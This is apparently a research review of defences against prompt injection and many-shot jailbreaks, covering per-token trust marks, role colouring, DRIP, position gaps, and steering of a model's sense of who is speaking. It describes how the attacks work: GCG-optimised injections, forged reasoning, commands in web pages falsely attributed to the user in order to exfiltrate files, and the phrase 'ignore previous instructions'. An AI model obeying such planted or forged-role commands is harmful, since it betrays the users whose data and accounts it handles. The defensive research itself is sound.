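Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, did this with a method they call AIR. Each layer has its own table $S^{(\ell)}$, with one trainable vector per privilege level. Before layer $\ell$ processes the token at position $i$, the model looks up the token's level $p_i$ and adds the matching vector:

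$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + S^{(\ell)}_{p_i}$$

The method adds a vector for each token's privilege level at every layer and once more after the last. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so three privilege levels need $33 \times 3 \times 4{,}096$, or about 400,000, new parameters, which is 0.005% of the model's total. The vectors can add up from layer to layer, so the mark can grow as the residual stream grows.

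Kariyappa and Suh compare adding marks deeper in the network to how models encode word order. Early models added position vectors only at the input, while many recent ones supply position information in every layer's attention. The comparison makes the design plausible, but it isn't evidence that privilege works the same way.

The experiments used three base models, which were first taught to follow instructions with clean Alpaca data. Each model was then trained to resist planted instructions, either by supervised fine-tuning, as in StruQ, or with preference pairs, as in SecAlign. The training was the same for delimiters, ISE and AIR. System and user instructions had the highest privilege level, outside data the middle level, and the model's own output the lowest.

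Fixed attacks succeeded too rarely to distinguish the three designs. Their success rate was at most 1% against any defended model, and at most 3.8% even without attack training. The next table therefore shows results for GCG, an attack that optimised 100 tokens placed before the planted instruction.

| Model and attack training | No attack training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
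| Llama 3.2-3B, fine-tuning | 77.5% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 99.5% | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 99.5% | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, preference pairs | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference pairs | 99.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, preference pairs | 99.5% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR had the lowest rate in all six comparisons. The paper reports a 1.6 to 9.2 times improvement over the next-best method, though the last row works out to only 1.4 times. ISE also did much better than delimiters on the two larger models, even though all the models had been trained on attacks. Wu and colleagues had found that attack training removed most of ISE's benefit, but they tested handwritten attacks and injections revised by GPT-4o. Marking every token seems to matter more against attacks found by a search that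 uses the model's gradients.

GCG attacked the marked models themselves, so it could search for words that worked despite the mark. It ran for only 50 rounds against the fine-tuned models and 200 against those trained on preference pairs, and a longer search might succeed more often. Kariyappa and Suh calculated these rates from the probability that a model assigned to the word "hacked!", whereas other papers count actual responses.

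It is also unclear how much of AIR's advantage comes from reaching the later layers. AIR adds 33 vectors where ISE adds one, so its mark may just be stronger, and the paper doesn't compare it with a single, larger vector at the input. Strength mattered for Qwen, whose running vectors are unusually large. AIR protected Qwen poorly until the researchers multiplied the size of the starting vectors by five. They enlarged ISE's starting vector by the same factor, which makes the comparison between the two methods on Qwen fairer.

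Most models kept their usefulness, except the fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, whose AlpacaEval win rate dropped by 4.2%. With preference pairs, AIR also had the highest separation and utility on SEP for all three models. But every test was a single exchange. ASIDE also looked good in single exchanges until *Heads of Security* tested it on a tool-using agent, so AIR needs to be tested on one too.

### Colouring against many-shot jailbreaks

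*Role embeddings*, an interim report co-written by Christopher Ackerman, tested repeated marks against a different attack, the many-shot jailbreak. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asks one more. Models pick up patterns from their input, and enough of these examples override their safety training.

Researchers track the attack through the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, or NLL, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. With $n$ examples in the prompt, it roughly follows a power law:

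$$\text{NLL}(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, with $C$ setting its height and $\alpha$ its steepness. If $C$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, 256 examples bring the NLL down to 0.38. If $C$ is raised to 3, the attacker needs about 990 examples to reach the same NLL. If $\alpha$ is halved instead, the attacker needs 65,536. According to *Role embeddings*, earlier attempts to train models against the attack had changed only the line's height, so its steepness became the main test.

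The report credits the idea of marking every token in this way to Cem Anil, who led the research that first described many-shot jailbreaks, and calls the method "coloring". Its colours are not learned. They are the model's existing embeddings of the words "user" and "assistant", and the model receives them at every layer except the last. If $r$ is the token's own colour, scaled to length 1, and $r'$ is the other colour, the running vector at a coloured position becomes

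$$h_i - (h_i \cdot r)\,r + \gamma\,\lVert h_i \rVert\, r - (h_i \cdot r')\,r'$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.5. The formula removes whatever the token already had in the direction of its own colour, replaces it with half the vector's length, and removes anything in the direction of the other colour. Take $h_i = (1, 2, 2)$, which has length 3, with the user colour along the first axis and the assistant colour along the second. A user token then becomes $(1.5, 0, 2)$. If an attacker's wording had pushed the token toward the assistant colour, this step would undo the push. And because the mark scales with the stream, it can't shrink by comparison as the stream grows.

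The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on about 2,000 examples. Some were many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user's message contained an invented conversation with made-up role labels. In these conversations, the fake assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user. The model trained only on proper replies to these jailbreaks. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences to continue. A control model had the same training without colours.

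Colouring flattened the slope more than the control training did, and colouring at every layer worked better than colouring the embeddings alone. Control training sometimes made the insult attack more effective. The researchers suspected that the model had picked up the style of Claude, which had written the insults and much of the training data.

The coloured model also became worse than the control at continuing number sequences, though less so when only the embeddings had colours. The two results could be connected. A user teaching the model a number pattern and an attacker both supply a series of examples in the user's colour, so a model that learns to give such examples less weight will also learn less from honest ones. The researchers attributed the side effect to the small amount of training, which came after Llama's own post-training.

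Colours can help against a many-shot jailbreak because the attack includes imitation assistant turns, and the colours show that the assistant didn't write them. Marking the source of text would normally be no help against an attack that comes from the user. Some prompt injections also forge a role, for example by planting a fake answer before a new instruction, so the experiment is some evidence that a repeated mark can weaken them. It doesn't show that a model would ignore a plain command in an email, since there was no colour for outside data and the model was never tested on reading an instruction without obeying it.

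A later paper, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), weakens the case for colours even against this attack. It fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples with no colours. This flattened the slope (from −0.013 to 0.001 for the insult attack), so further examples no longer helped the attacker. Jailbreaks with 48 examples almost never worked, and the model could still learn from harmless examples. Even without this training, stripping real role tags from the user's text stopped the attack on three of four datasets.

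Ackerman and Panickssery's main results don't use colouring, which they discuss only in an appendix. The interim report's comparison still holds for its own small training run. But if full fine-tuning on twice as many examples can flatten the slope without colours, the colours in that run may mostly have compensated for too little training.

### DRIP's learned shift and its shortcut

Liu, Lin and Dong (2025), in *DRIP*, combined a mark at the input with a change at the very end of the network. The input mark is a learned shift. If $e$ is the embedding of a token in the outside data, written as a row, the model replaces it with

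$$e' = e + eW + b$$

where $W$ is a trainable matrix and $b$ a trainable vector. Instruction tokens keep their ordinary embeddings. If $W$ is zero, every data token moves by the same $b$, which is an ordinary colour. If $b$ is zero and $W$ has the right values, the formula becomes ASIDE's rotation. DRIP lets training choose among these and many other possibilities, at a cost of about 17 million parameters, or 0.21% of an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

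Liu and colleagues found that the shift was largest for tokens at the start of the data and in phrases such as "ignore all instructions". They interpret this as a sign that the layer detects attempts to give orders. But the formula uses only the token's own embedding, so the shift for "ignore" is the same in an attack as in "you can ignore my last email". At most, the layer has learned which words tend to be risky, and an attacker can use other words.

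The change at the end is a shortcut from the instruction to the answer. The email can influence $h_{\text{out}}$, the final vector from which a model normally picks its next token. DRIP averages this with the final vector at the last token of the instruction:

$$h' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{\text{out}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{\text{instr}}$$

Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so if the instruction comes before the email, nothing in the email can change $h_{\text{instr}}$. Suppose $h_{\text{instr}}$ scores the first word of a summary 6 points above "Hacked". An attacker must then make $h_{\text{out}}$ score "Hacked" more than 6 points above that word, whereas without the shortcut any lead would be enough. The attacker's influence has no fixed limit, so the shortcut makes an attack harder but not impossible.

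The researchers trained the model on preference pairs in which the planted and genuine instructions came from the same dataset, as in StruQ. The preferred answers treated a planted instruction as content, for instance by translating it when the task was translation.

GCG succeeded 1.1% of the time against the resulting Llama model and 3.4% against Mistral-7B, compared with more than 66% for every other defence in the paper. On InjecAgent, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 64.2% to 0.5%, compared with 0% for SecAlign. DRIP kept far more of the model's usefulness than SecAlign, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 83.9%, compared with 64.6% for SecAlign and 85.4% for the undefended model.

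The paper's comparison with ISE is not informative because the training of its ISE models evidently failed. They had win rates of 16.4% and 1.6%, whereas Wu et al. and Kariyappa and Suh both trained usable ISE models. The paper does not compare DRIP with AIR.

Removing or replacing one part of DRIP at a time gave these results on Llama:

| Version of DRIP | SEP separation | AlpacaEval win rate | GCG successes |
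|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.9% | 83.9% | 1.1% |
| No shortcut | 84.9% | 83.0% | 62.8% |
| Vectors compressed and joined, not averaged | 75.7% | 70.1% | 0% |
| One colour in place of the learned shift | 90.1% | 76.7% | 0% |
| Planted instructions from a different dataset | 81.0% | 85.0% | 69.9% |
| Trained on wanted answers only | 58.5% | 71.9% | 0% |

Without the shortcut, GCG attacks usually succeeded despite the mark. The shortcut was also not enough when planted instructions came from a different dataset than genuine ones. Chen and colleagues had suspected the same weakness in the BIPIA defence. A plain colour was more secure than the learned shift on both measures, but its win rate was 7 points lower, so the extra parameters mainly preserved usefulness. No version kept the shortcut without the mark, so we can't tell from the table whether the mark helped resist GCG.

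The GCG test is also unusually favorable to the shortcut, which Liu and colleagues describe as a connection to the first token of the output. They count a GCG attack as successful only if the response begins with "hacked", so an email assistant that started with a proper summary and then forwarded the mail as the attacker wanted would pass. On SEP, where the telltale word can appear anywhere in the response, the model did slightly better without the shortcut.

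A further problem arises if the user writes again after the assistant has read the email. The last instruction token then comes after the stranger's text and can attend to it, so the attacker can influence the vector $h_{\text{instr}}$. DRIP's developers tested mainly single exchanges and expect longer conversations to need additional mechanisms.

### Small gains, and steering without training

Published results probably make these designs look better than they are, because researchers are more likely to write up an idea that worked. In a 2026 online discussion, one researcher said that a group had been trying marks and related designs, and that some of its pilots showed small gains over baselines. The researcher gave no figures and didn't name the models or attacks, so the comment is weaker evidence than AIR's six controlled comparisons. It is also compatible with those comparisons, because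 training with delimiters had already stopped the fixed attacks, and anyone who tested AIR with those attacks alone would have found almost no gain.

A reader in the same discussion suggested having the application switch on the model's own internal signal for each token's source. This intervention, a kind of steering, would require no training. *Role embeddings* includes a crude version, which added the two colours to the embeddings of a model that had not been fine-tuned with them. This flattened the slope of the jailbreak but also made the model's proper replies to the attack less probable. Fine-tuning with the colours removed that side effect.

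Early attempts to steer a model's sense of role were discouraging. Charles Ye, who posts as charlescye, said that his team's first good results turned out not to be robust. In *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, Mogford (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 16 harmful questions, each with a forged passage of reasoning that justified an answer. Steering along the direction that a classifier used to recognise the model's own reasoning barely changed how often the attack worked. Steering along a direction chosen specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones also had little effect, lowering the success rate from 75% to 62% at most. Mogford concluded that the method was too weak to settle the matter.

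A group on the CAMBRIA training programme had more success in July 2026. In *Steering role confusion*, they planted a command to send out private data in a web page, and asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise the page. One version of the page had a typed line before the command attributing it to the user, and the other attributed it to a tool. The group averaged the model's running vectors over the command's tokens in each version and subtracted one average from the other:

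$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{user}} - \bar{h}_{\text{tool}}$$

They then added a multiple of $v$ to the command's tokens at layer 11, without changing the text. Pushing the command toward "user" raised the attack success rate from nearly 0% to nearly 80%, and pushing it toward "tool" lowered the rate to nearly 0%. They ran each setting 50 times.

The different outcome may come from the choice of direction. Mogford used a direction that was good for recognising a role, but such a direction doesn't necessarily affect behaviour. The experiments also involved different roles. According to a comment under the CAMBRIA post, five other people reported failing to make steering work, and all of them had tested forged reasoning, not commands posing as the user's.

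The CAMBRIA result is good evidence that an internal signal for role can decide whether this model obeys a command, which gives developers of token marks a specific signal to target. As a defence, steering that signal is at a much earlier stage than AIR. The group knew which tokens made up the attack and steered only those. An application would have to steer the whole web page, and the group did not measure whether the model could still summarise a page steered that way. The group suggests reducing the "user" signal only where it is abnormally high inside a tool's output. That would disturb less ordinary text, but an attacker could then try to write a command that the model obeys and this check misses.

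## Whether a trained model reads the mark or the writing style

A model can still use style cues (features of a text's wording or format) to decide what to obey, even when every token is correctly marked as trusted or untrusted. A stranger who emails the user controls all of the email's style cues, so the marks protect the user only if the model relies on them when they conflict with those cues.

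Most of the evidence on whether models follow the mark or the writing style comes from models that use delimiters, not token marks. It shows how strongly style influences a model even when the delimiters label a message correctly. Labeling every token might reduce that influence.

### A classifier for perceived role

In an ordinary conversation, a user message is marked by its tags (the delimiters and role name around it) and also sounds like a user, so a classifier trained to recognise user messages could pick up either the tags or the style. Ye and colleagues separated the two with 250 passages of ordinary web text. They wrapped five copies of each passage in the tags of five different roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. All five copies had the same words, so a classifier could distinguish them only by the tags' effect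 on the running vectors.

At each layer, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a token's role from its vector. The classifier outputs a probability for each role. They call the probability of "user" the token's Userness and the probability of "reasoning" its CoTness, from "chain of thought".

They applied the classifier to a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, CoTness averaged 85% on the model's reasoning and at most 5% on the other text. When the researchers removed every tag, CoTness on the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

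A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. The table shows the average Userness of user-written text, first with the correct tags and then with the tags for tool output.

| Model | With user tags | With tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The last column is not close to zero, so the tags alone did not determine the perceived role, but they did have some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, the odds of "user" fell from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1, a large change that looks smaller in percentages. In the other three models, the odds fell by about half at most.

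Ye and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the boundary between roles is absent from a model's internal representation. A tag may shift a token's vector in several directions, and the writing style may shift it further in some of them. A classifier that combines all these directions would then predict the role that the style suggests, even though a different classifier could still recover the tag. Zverev and colleagues' classifier did recover the source after several layers in a model that used only delimiters. The information about the source is probably still there, so the important question is whether later layers use it.

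### From perceived role to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether perceived role affects behaviour by adding text that imitated a model's own reasoning to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models from 2025 complied with at most 4% of the requests without this text and about 60% on average with it. The rate with the text ranged from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to more than 80% for o4-mini and the gpt-oss models.

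The researchers then had another language model reword each forgery in ordinary language while keeping its argument. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and in gpt-oss-20b the average CoTness of the forged text fell from 79% to 29%. Forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded almost as often as those with plausible ones (60% versus 63%). The models evidently responded much more to the style of the forgery than to its reasoning.

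Across the 626 original and reworded forgeries, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. The correlation is strong, but rewording changes many features of a text at once, and any of them could have affected whether the model obeyed.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. They varied only the text around the command, in 212 ways, some of which falsely attributed it to the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The researchers measured Userness on the command's own tokens, before the model had generated anything.

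False attribution to the user could raise both Userness and obedience, so the researchers fitted a regression that accounts for it. If $p$ is the probability of success and $U$ is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, the result is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

where $D_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the surrounding text attributes the command to the user, $D_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if it attributes it to a tool, and each is otherwise 0. For a command attributed to a tool, the predicted success rate is 17% when $U$ is 0.2 and 55% when $U$ is 0.5. Userness therefore helps to predict obedience even among commands with the same stated source.

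According to the paper, a model can resist an injection by recognising either that the text comes from a source with no authority or that it resembles a familiar kind of attack. Recognising attacks works only until somebody finds a new kind, and it can make the model less useful. A model that learns to distrust forged reasoning because of its style must also distrust its own reasoning, because the two read alike. A model that relied on a token mark could avoid this problem, since its own reasoning would carry a mark that the forgery lacked.

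### Mogford's replication and Ye's reply

Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card and found effects in the same direction, but disagreed about the cause. Mogford compared the classifier to a thermometer, which detects a fever but doesn't produce it. Style might separately change the classifier's reading and the model's obedience, in which case correcting the perceived role would not stop the attack.

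Mogford's steering tests seemed to support this at first, but Mogford withdrew the conclusion because steering had barely changed obedience, even along the direction chosen to change it. In those tests, the original forgeries succeeded 75% of the time and the reworded ones 25%, even when steering had brought CoTness to about 93% for both.

A stronger method, activation patching, replaces a model's running vectors in one run with those from another. Mogford replaced the vectors of each successful forgery with those of its reworded version at three layers, and the attack success rate fell from 75% to 25%. Random changes of the same size lowered it just as much, so patching may simply have damaged the forged passage. Replacing only the part that the classifier uses had too small an effect to measure, and when Mogford enlarged that part, the rate fell no further than with an equally enlarged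 random part.

Two other findings led Mogford to lean toward the view that CoTness tracks the success of forgeries without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded vectors lay outside the directions that the classifier uses, and CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries written in the same style. Neither finding is decisive. Rewording changes many things unrelated to obedience, so most of the difference would probably lie outside those directions even if perceived role were the cause. With only 16 questions, there was also little variation in success within each style for CoTness to predict.

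Charles Ye replied under Mogford's post. He agreed that the classifier's direction only measures perceived role and doesn't cause the behaviour. He said the paper's causal claim rests on instrumental variables, a method from economics in which researchers change something that affects the suspected cause and should affect the outcome only through it. In the web page experiment, they changed the text around the command. Obedience couldn't have caused Userness, because the researchers measured Userness first. A hidden common cause would have to vary with the real tags, respond to false attributions and influence obedience, and Ye argued that anything meeting all three conditions would be the perceived role or a component of it. He acknowledged that the experiment with forged reasoning was harder to interpret, because rewording changes so much.

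The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the surrounding text affects obedience only through perceived role. The text might also, for example, make the command stand out from the rest of the article. The CAMBRIA group's steering experiment in *Steering role confusion* is better evidence because it left all the text unchanged. It also passed the kind of control that Mogford's patching had failed, since steering in random directions had much less effect on the attack success rate. A classifier trained with Ye and colleagues' method confirmed that the steering changed the perceived role. Perceived role is therefore very likely a cause of obedience to commands that pose as the user's, at least in gpt-oss-20b. The cause is still uncertain for forged reasoning, which the CAMBRIA group did not test.

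### Two shortcuts in a controlled experiment

Training a model to respect roles doesn't necessarily make it use the role labels. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned to rank system messages above user messages. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence cancelling that restriction. The sentence had the authority to do so only when it was in the system message, not the user message.

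The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%. Fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to the source, apparently because the model learned to reject that kind of sentence wherever it appeared. A test that put attacks only in user messages would have given the fine-tuned model a nearly perfect score.

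Wang and colleagues trained only on harmless examples and tested only on attacks, so that a model could not succeed by memorising attacks. Their training set had about 2,300 examples, in which the system message gave a task and the user message could be read as either data for that task or a separate request. In one example, the task was to predict whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The model was supposed to reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question. In the tests, the system message set up a password check, and the attacker tried to get past it or extract the system prompt.

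Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved greatly after this training but still failed against some easy attacks. One asked for a grammar check, which resembled the tasks in the training set's system messages. The researchers suspected that the model was obeying certain kinds of task, whichever message they were in. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, the model's answers stayed largely the same. After they added swapped examples to the training data, resistance to one set of prompt-extraction attacks rose from 33% to 96%.

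This model had learned a different shortcut, which was to treat whatever came closest to the start of the input as the instruction. When the researchers put general instructions such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main task in the system message, performance against one kind of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Putting them after the task lowered performance much less. Inserting empty tokens before the task, or only changing its position numbers, also made the model gradually stop treating the task as an instruction.

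Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b. The probability of "system" approached 100% for the first tokens of conversations without tags, but reached only about 5% for a correctly tagged system message inserted 100 tokens into the input.

### A gap in the position numbers

Adding training examples that placed general instructions before the task made models rely less on the start-of-text shortcut. But Wang and colleagues expected models to keep finding new shortcuts, so they also tried strengthening the signal that marks each token's source. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token would normally have position $k+1$. They gave it position $k+1+d$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512, and continued counting from there. The order of tokens within each message stayed the same.

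The attacker can't remove this gap by writing text, because the application controls the numbering. The gap changes the position number of every user token, so each token carries a cue, much like a token mark. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each version of Llama resisted. "Trained delimiters" means the researchers also fine-tuned the delimiters' embeddings.

| Attack set | No fine-tuning | Initial data | Initial data, trained delimiters | Initial data, position gap | Swapped examples added, no gap |
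|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

With the same data, the gap helped more than trained delimiters on three of the four sets. Results were similar for Gemma-2-9b-it, whose resistance to extraction rose from 70% to 92% and resistance to hijacking from 37% to 50%. Models with the gap also resisted attacks better after training on swapped examples. They performed about as well as the other fine-tuned models on ordinary password checks.

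This supports the idea that a cue at every token is easier to learn than one at the boundary. But adding swapped examples without the gap helped Llama more than the gap alone did on all the sets except one, where they tied.

The gap is also less distinctive than a colour. Llama's attention uses the difference between two tokens' position numbers, so the gap acts as extra distance between trusted and untrusted text. A system message of several thousand tokens already has distances of more than 512 between its own tokens. The experiments covered only two roles and fixed collections of attacks, so they can't show how well the gap would work in a long conversation or against an optimised attack.

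### When style is right 99% of the time

During training, a model can learn to rely on a token's mark or on writing style, and the training data largely determine how much it gains by learning to use the mark. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 examples in which it must either obey a sentence or treat it as data, and the mark always indicates the right choice. If style and mark agree in 99% of the examples, a model that uses only style is right in 9,900 of them, and learning the mark can improve its answers on at most the other 100.

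Training usually minimises a loss that also takes account of confidence. If style agrees with the mark in a share $a$ of the examples, the lowest average loss that a model can reach from style alone is

$$H(a) = -a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)$$

With neither cue, and with the two answers equally common, the lowest possible loss is 0.693. With the mark, it can approach zero.

| Examples where style and mark agree | Accuracy from style alone | Lowest loss from style alone | Share of the possible improvement |
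|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.008 | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0% |

When the mark and the writing style agree on 99% of examples, a model that uses style alone gets 92% of the possible improvement. It can get the remaining 8% by using the mark, but also by learning to recognise the 100 exceptions. If all 100 contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions", the model can learn to distrust that phrase and judge everything else by style. It would then get every training example right without using the mark, and an attacker could avoid the phrase.

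Developers can keep a model from relying on writing style by including every sentence in the training data twice, once marked trusted and once marked untrusted, with a different correct response for each. For example, "Delete my old mail" would require a call to the tool that deletes mail when marked trusted, but might require only a summary saying that the sender asked for the deletion when marked untrusted. A model that uses only style must treat both copies alike, so it is right at most half the time.

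The pairs must also rule out cues other than wording. In Wang and colleagues' swapped examples, the kind of task no longer predicted the source, but the system message still always came first, and the model learned to use position instead. StruQ's training examples left a similar shortcut because the planted instructions always came at the end of the data. The cleanest pair changes only the mark and keeps the words, positions and surrounding text the same. Such pairs are easy to build with token marks. With delimiters, developers can build pairs that are nearly as clean by changing only the role name in a header.

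### Training can erase the mark

A model may also discard a mark before later layers can use it. *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs*, the interim report on colouring, describes how this could happen when developers add colours to an already trained model. The colours disturb vectors that the model's layers have learned to process, so the loss rises at first. Training could then lower the loss just by teaching the model to subtract the colours, which would restore its original behaviour.

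The report calls this a local minimum, meaning a solution that no small change to the weights improves, though a better one exists. The better solution uses the colours, because they help the model avoid being misled by formats. Whether training finds it depends partly on how often using the colours helps on the training examples.

Erasing a colour can be cheap. Suppose that the trusted colour is $+c$ and the untrusted colour is $-c$, and let $u$ be the vector of length 1 in the direction of $c$. A layer can remove both colours with the same operation:

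$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

If a word has the embedding (3, 4) and the trusted and untrusted colours are (0, 1) and (0, −1), its trusted copy is (3, 5) and its untrusted copy is (3, 3). The operation turns both into (3, 0), which also removes the word's own value of 4 in that direction. In a real model this loss may be tiny, because the colour may lie in a direction that words hardly use, where it is as easy to erase as it is to read.

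The report suggests blocking part of the training signal to make it slightly harder for the model to compensate for the colours that mark the tokens. Repeating the colours at every layer should also help. Storing the mark in a read-only dimension prevents the model from erasing it, but the model can still ignore it by leaving its weights on that dimension at zero. Paired examples address both problems, because a model that erases or ignores the mark gets half of the pairs wrong.

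### Removing the mark, then the style

To find out what a marked model relies on, researchers could write each command in two styles, one that reads like a user's request and one that reads like part of a document. They would then give both versions each mark, keeping everything else the same. A model that relied entirely on one cue would behave as follows:

| Style of the command | Mark | If the model uses only the mark | If the model uses only style |
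|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Trusted | Obeys | Obeys |
| Request | Untrusted | Doesn't obey | Obeys |
| Document | Trusted | Obeys | Doesn't obey |
| Document | Untrusted | Doesn't obey | Doesn't obey |

Only the middle two rows distinguish the two kinds of model. A real model would probably use both cues, so the useful result is how much each cue changes how often the model obeys.

Removing the cues inside the model would give more direct evidence of the cause. Researchers would replace the mark on each untrusted command with a neutral value and leave the text unchanged. If the model then obeyed those commands more often, it had been using the mark. Zverev and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they switched to unrotated embeddings, which showed that the mark mattered but not how much the writing style still influenced the model.

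The researchers would then restore the mark and remove the style. They could find a style direction by averaging the model's vectors over the commands written as requests and subtracting the average for those written as documents, with the same mark on both:

$$s = \bar{h}_{\text{request}} - \bar{h}_{\text{document}}$$

If deleting the component along $s$ made the model obey fewer untrusted commands, style had been contributing to its obedience. Mogford's results show why this inference needs controls. Deleting a random component of the same size should have much less effect, and steering along a direction known to affect obedience should change how often the model obeys. The model should still be able to do ordinary tasks.

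The style direction $s$ could overlap with the direction that represents the mark, as Ye and colleagues' results with delimiters would suggest. Deleting one would then remove part of the other, so the researchers would also have to test the part of $s$ at right angles to the mark's direction. A large overlap would be a serious weakness, because an attacker could choose words that imitate a trusted mark's effect inside the model, even if the input was marked correctly. The test should therefore include texts optimised to produce this effect as well as ordinary requests.

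A single direction may not capture all of a text's style, as the CAMBRIA group pointed out, so if deleting $s$ didn't change the model's obedience, that would be only weak evidence that style doesn't matter. Comparing the four kinds of command doesn't depend on finding the right direction. If the model often obeyed untrusted commands that read like requests but not those that read like documents, it would be relying on style, even if deleting $s$ had no effect.

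## Whether marks must be present from pretraining or can be added later

ISE, ASIDE and AIR all added marks to models that had already finished pretraining. Those models had been trained on large amounts of unmarked text, in which only wording and format showed who was speaking. If models learn during pretraining to identify speakers by wording and format, marks added later may never fully replace those cues.

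### The case for each route

Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, suspects that models inherit much of their role behaviour from pretraining and that later training would have difficulty overriding it. This is plausible because a model has to work out who is speaking to predict the next word of an interview or a forum thread, and style helps it do so. Instruction tuning then introduces roles to a model that can already use style. When style is right 99% of the time, as in the earlier example, the model gains little by learning the roles.

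A model trained with the mark from the first step would at least not learn to rely on style before it had a chance to learn the mark. This would also avoid disturbing a trained model by adding colours to it, a disturbance that further training can reduce by erasing the colours.

One argument for adding marks later is that pretraining a large model is very expensive, and a developer who wants marks from the start can't reuse an existing model. Another is that pretraining text doesn't come with trust labels. Software can find each word's position by counting, but it can't work out from a web page who had the authority to give instructions to whom.

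### Marking a pretraining corpus

Marking all web text as untrusted would teach the model nothing about trust. This is the simplest rule, since no web page has authority over the model, but it adds the same colour $c$ to every token. Each token's embedding $E_t$ becomes $E_t + c$, so the model would only learn a slightly different embedding matrix.

Adding a little trusted text provides only a weak signal. Suppose 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, or a billion tokens, is trusted. If using the mark lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of those tokens and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss over the corpus falls by only 0.0001. To strengthen the signal, a developer could repeat the trusted text more often or look for documents that contain both trusted and untrusted text.

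Marking text from reputable publishers as trusted would balance the amounts of trusted and untrusted text, but it would teach the model that "trusted" means reliable, when it should mean that the model may follow instructions in the text. An encyclopedia article can be accurate, but an assistant still shouldn't delete mail because the article tells it to. Text in which one person asks and another responds is more useful for teaching this. In a help forum, for example, software could mark the question as trusted and an email pasted into it as untrusted.

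Even if the pretraining data contains marks, next-word prediction teaches obedience only indirectly. Suppose that replies in the corpus carry out 60% of the requests marked trusted and 5% of the requests in pasted text. A model that predicts the corpus perfectly will reproduce these rates. It will have learned that the mark matters, but later training would still have to push the first rate toward 100% and the second toward zero. Developers could write artificial documents in which replies follow the marks more consistently, though these would look much like fine-tuning examples.

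No published model appears to have been pretrained with trust marks. The nearest evidence comes from models trained with labels for a text's source, quality or reliability.

### What models learn from source labels

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They trained the model to predict the text but not the domain. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

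A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with labels in this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but labels also helped at three other model sizes and on two other collections of web text.

Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so the label only had to show which documents belonged together, and its meaning didn't matter. This is encouraging for token marks, which have no meaning before training. But coarse labels helped less. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", lost about half of the gain, and a trust mark with two values is even coarser.

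The model came to depend on the labels. When the researchers kept the labels until the end of training and then tested the model without them, its average dropped to 50.3%. This dependence would be an advantage for a trust mark, because the application always supplies the mark.

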